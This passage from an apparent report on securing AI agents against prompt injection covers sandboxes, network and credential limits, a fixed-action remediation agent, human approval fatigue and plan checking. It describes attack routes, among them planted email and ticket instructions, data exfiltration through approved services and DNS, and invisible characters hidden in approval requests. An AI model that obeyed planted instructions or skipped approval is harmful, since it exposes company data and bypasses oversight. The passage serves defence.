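A sandbox should also contain as few general-purpose commands as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a standard file-search command can run programs on the files it finds, and recommend a special search tool that can't.

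Work that leaves the sandbox still needs checking. A hijacked coding agent can add a reference to a malicious package in the code without downloading the package itself, and the developer may install it later.

Network limits can fail if the company approves services too broadly. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service, and SalesBleed did so through DNS lookups. A list of permitted destinations should therefore exclude any service that forwards requests elsewhere, and the limits should also cover DNS lookups.

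Credentials limit what an agent can do in systems outside the sandbox. An agent should have at most the permissions of the person it works for, and usually far fewer. A valid credential shows that a system will let the agent in, but it does not "inherently establish which specific actions are authorized" (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026). For instance, the nightly agent may need only to read the mailbox. If its credential also permits sending and deleting, an attacker who plants an instruction in an email could use the agent to do both.

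Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. Cline's npm token still worked on February 17, perhaps two weeks after it was stolen, whereas a token that expired after an hour would not have. An intruder could still publish a bad version within that hour, so the agent also needs to be separate from the release system. It should not share a cache, account or computer with any job that can publish software, and credentials for publishing test versions should not work for real releases.

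Researchers have studied these measures less than attacks. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 presented attacks and 12 defences, but only two dealt with operations. The review found little work on revoking an agent's permissions, which a company has to do quickly once it suspects an injection.

### A security agent with six permitted actions

The remediation agent built by Koutidis and colleagues responds to attacks on a company's computers. Its model can only choose from six kinds of action and can't write commands. It can block a network address, stop a running program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script from a prepared template.

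The model supplies the target, such as a network address. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right format and inserts it into a ready-made command. It then checks that the command uses only approved programs and contains no characters that could start a second command. The agent can take only a limited number of actions in each cycle and must wait before repeating one.

The researchers tested the agent with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, using an open model with 14 billion parameters. It proposed 41 actions.

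| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 26 | 36 address blocks | Right action and target |
| Opening a remote connection to the attacker | 14 | 1 program to stop | Right action, wrong target |
| Using a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Right address, but no account disabled |

None of the 41 actions ran, because the researchers had set the system to require approval. Proposals took 19 to 58 seconds. According to the paper, the format check would have rejected the wrong target, and the fixed list kept the mistake about the account within safe bounds.

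The second claim is generous. Blocking an address is a permitted action, but an intruder with a working account could log in from another address. The agent also proposed only one action for the 14 alerts about the remote connection. A fixed list of permitted actions can rule out outrageous ones, but the agent can still choose a poor response from the list.

The test gives more evidence about a model's ordinary mistakes than about attacks. The paper mentions one alert with planted text, which the agent handled correctly, and gives no attack success rate for the permitted actions. An attacker might try to get the agent to block a customer or supplier, whose address would pass the format check because it is valid. A company could add a list of addresses that the agent must never block, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

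The fixed list also leaves out repairs such as installing a patch. To allow these repairs, the company would need to extend the list or require a person to approve each one.

### When a person should approve an action

Approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo or that help an attacker even if someone notices them the next day. These include paying money, writing to anyone, changing access rights or security settings, and publishing software. Approval also makes sense for deleting emails or marking them as read, because either can hide a deadline. The agent can safely add a line to a draft without asking.

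Requiring approval for every action is likely to make approval ineffective as a safeguard. If the nightly agent requested approval for 60 small tasks, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take an employee half an hour every morning. Few people would keep doing that after a month without a bad request.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They cite research on mental fatigue and on app privacy notices, which found that people stop reading notices that annoy them. Other research they cite found that experts often ignore useful advice from algorithms, while laypeople often rely on it too much. Meta also lists blind approval as one way the Rule of Two can fail. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, makes the stronger claim that putting the burden on users is something "we know fails", but offers no data.

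None of this measures how often people approve an agent's malicious request, and neither do the tests of FIDES and Prudentia. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown. The remediation test shows how it could arise, because an analyst who had just approved 36 correct blocks in a row would have little reason to check the next request carefully, and that request had the wrong target.

Even a careful reviewer can miss an attack hidden in an approval request. For example, an email draft might contain private data in invisible characters. Reviewing by voice is harder because the listener can't look back over the text. The approval screen should show the exact recipient and content, reveal invisible characters, and state where each important detail came from. Adding "(reason: customer ticket, not checked)" to "Put the update on hold" gives the reviewer a reason to question the request.

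Software can at least make sure the agent doesn't skip the approval request. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check a CaMeL plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a map of all the paths the program could take and tests each path against rules. One rule for a security team requires an approval request before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Another requires every incident ticket the agent opens to be resolved or escalated later. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives an example of the failure and writes a new plan.

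CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test designed around such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours CaMeLoT because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT also caught unsafe plans that a model wrote after a user told it to hurry and skip the approval. But the rule only checks that the plan requests approval first, so the approval tool itself still has to stop the program when the reviewer refuses.

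### Official guidance

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives general advice that fits these designs, which is to limit what successful attacks can reach. Nikolaou and colleagues report that OWASP ranks prompt injection as the most significant risk for agent applications.

The US standards agency NIST gives a more specific rule in a 2023 guide to industrial control systems, which is not about language models. As Koutidis and colleagues describe it, automated responses should use only actions that the system's operators have vetted. In a factory or power station, a wrong response can stop a machine or disconnect a sensor. An inspector can also audit this rule easily by comparing the approved list with what the software permits, whereas it is harder to check whether a company has "limited the impact" of prompt injection.

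### The nightly agent redesigned

The nightly agent needs very few permissions to write a briefing and open tasks. The table compares its original design with a safer one.

| Step | Original permission | New permission | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | One account reads all the feeds and can also send mail | A program without a model uses a separate read-only credential for each feed; each credential expires after the run | More accounts to manage; a delayed run needs new credentials |
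| Follow links | The agent can open any web page | A separate program in a sandbox fetches pages from approved publishers | The agent misses useful pages elsewhere |
| Read | The model that reads outside text also has tools | A model without tools reads one item at a time and fills in fixed fields | Unusual requests end up under "other", and details are lost |
| Remember | The agent saves free-text notes | Software saves the fixed fields with a link to each source and deletes them after 30 days | The agent can't recall older or more complicated matters |
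| Write the briefing | Free text with images and live links | Plain text from templates, with the source beside each item | The briefing is longer and less pleasant to read |
| Open tasks | Any wording, and changes to existing tasks | New tasks with standard wording only, up to a nightly limit | Staff have to write unusual tasks themselves |
| Change planned work | The agent can put an update on hold | No permission; an employee decides after checking the IT department's records | Even a justified delay waits until morning |
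| Reply to customers | The agent can send a reply if given a mail tool | No permission; it can suggest a standard reply for an employee to send | Customers wait longer |

In this design, the ticket about bounced emails would produce three fields: the topic "email delivery", the product "mail server" and the ticket number. None of these fields can hold the claim that the IT staff had put off the update. The briefing would report one customer with an email problem, and the agent would open a standard task for the mail team. An employee who opened the ticket would see the claim in the customer's own words and could ask the IT staff about it.

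The reading model could still put false information in the fields. Text planted in an advisory might make it mark a critical flaw as minor, or assign the flaw to a product the company doesn't own. If the briefing included only serious flaws in the company's products, it would leave out that advisory.

Ordinary software can reduce this risk by searching each advisory for product names from the company's inventory and putting every match in the briefing, whatever the reading model reported. The model could suggest the order but could not remove an item. Staff would have to read more advisories about minor flaws each morning, and a forged advisory naming one of the company's products would appear among the real ones. The briefing would show who published it, but an employee would still have to check whether it was true.
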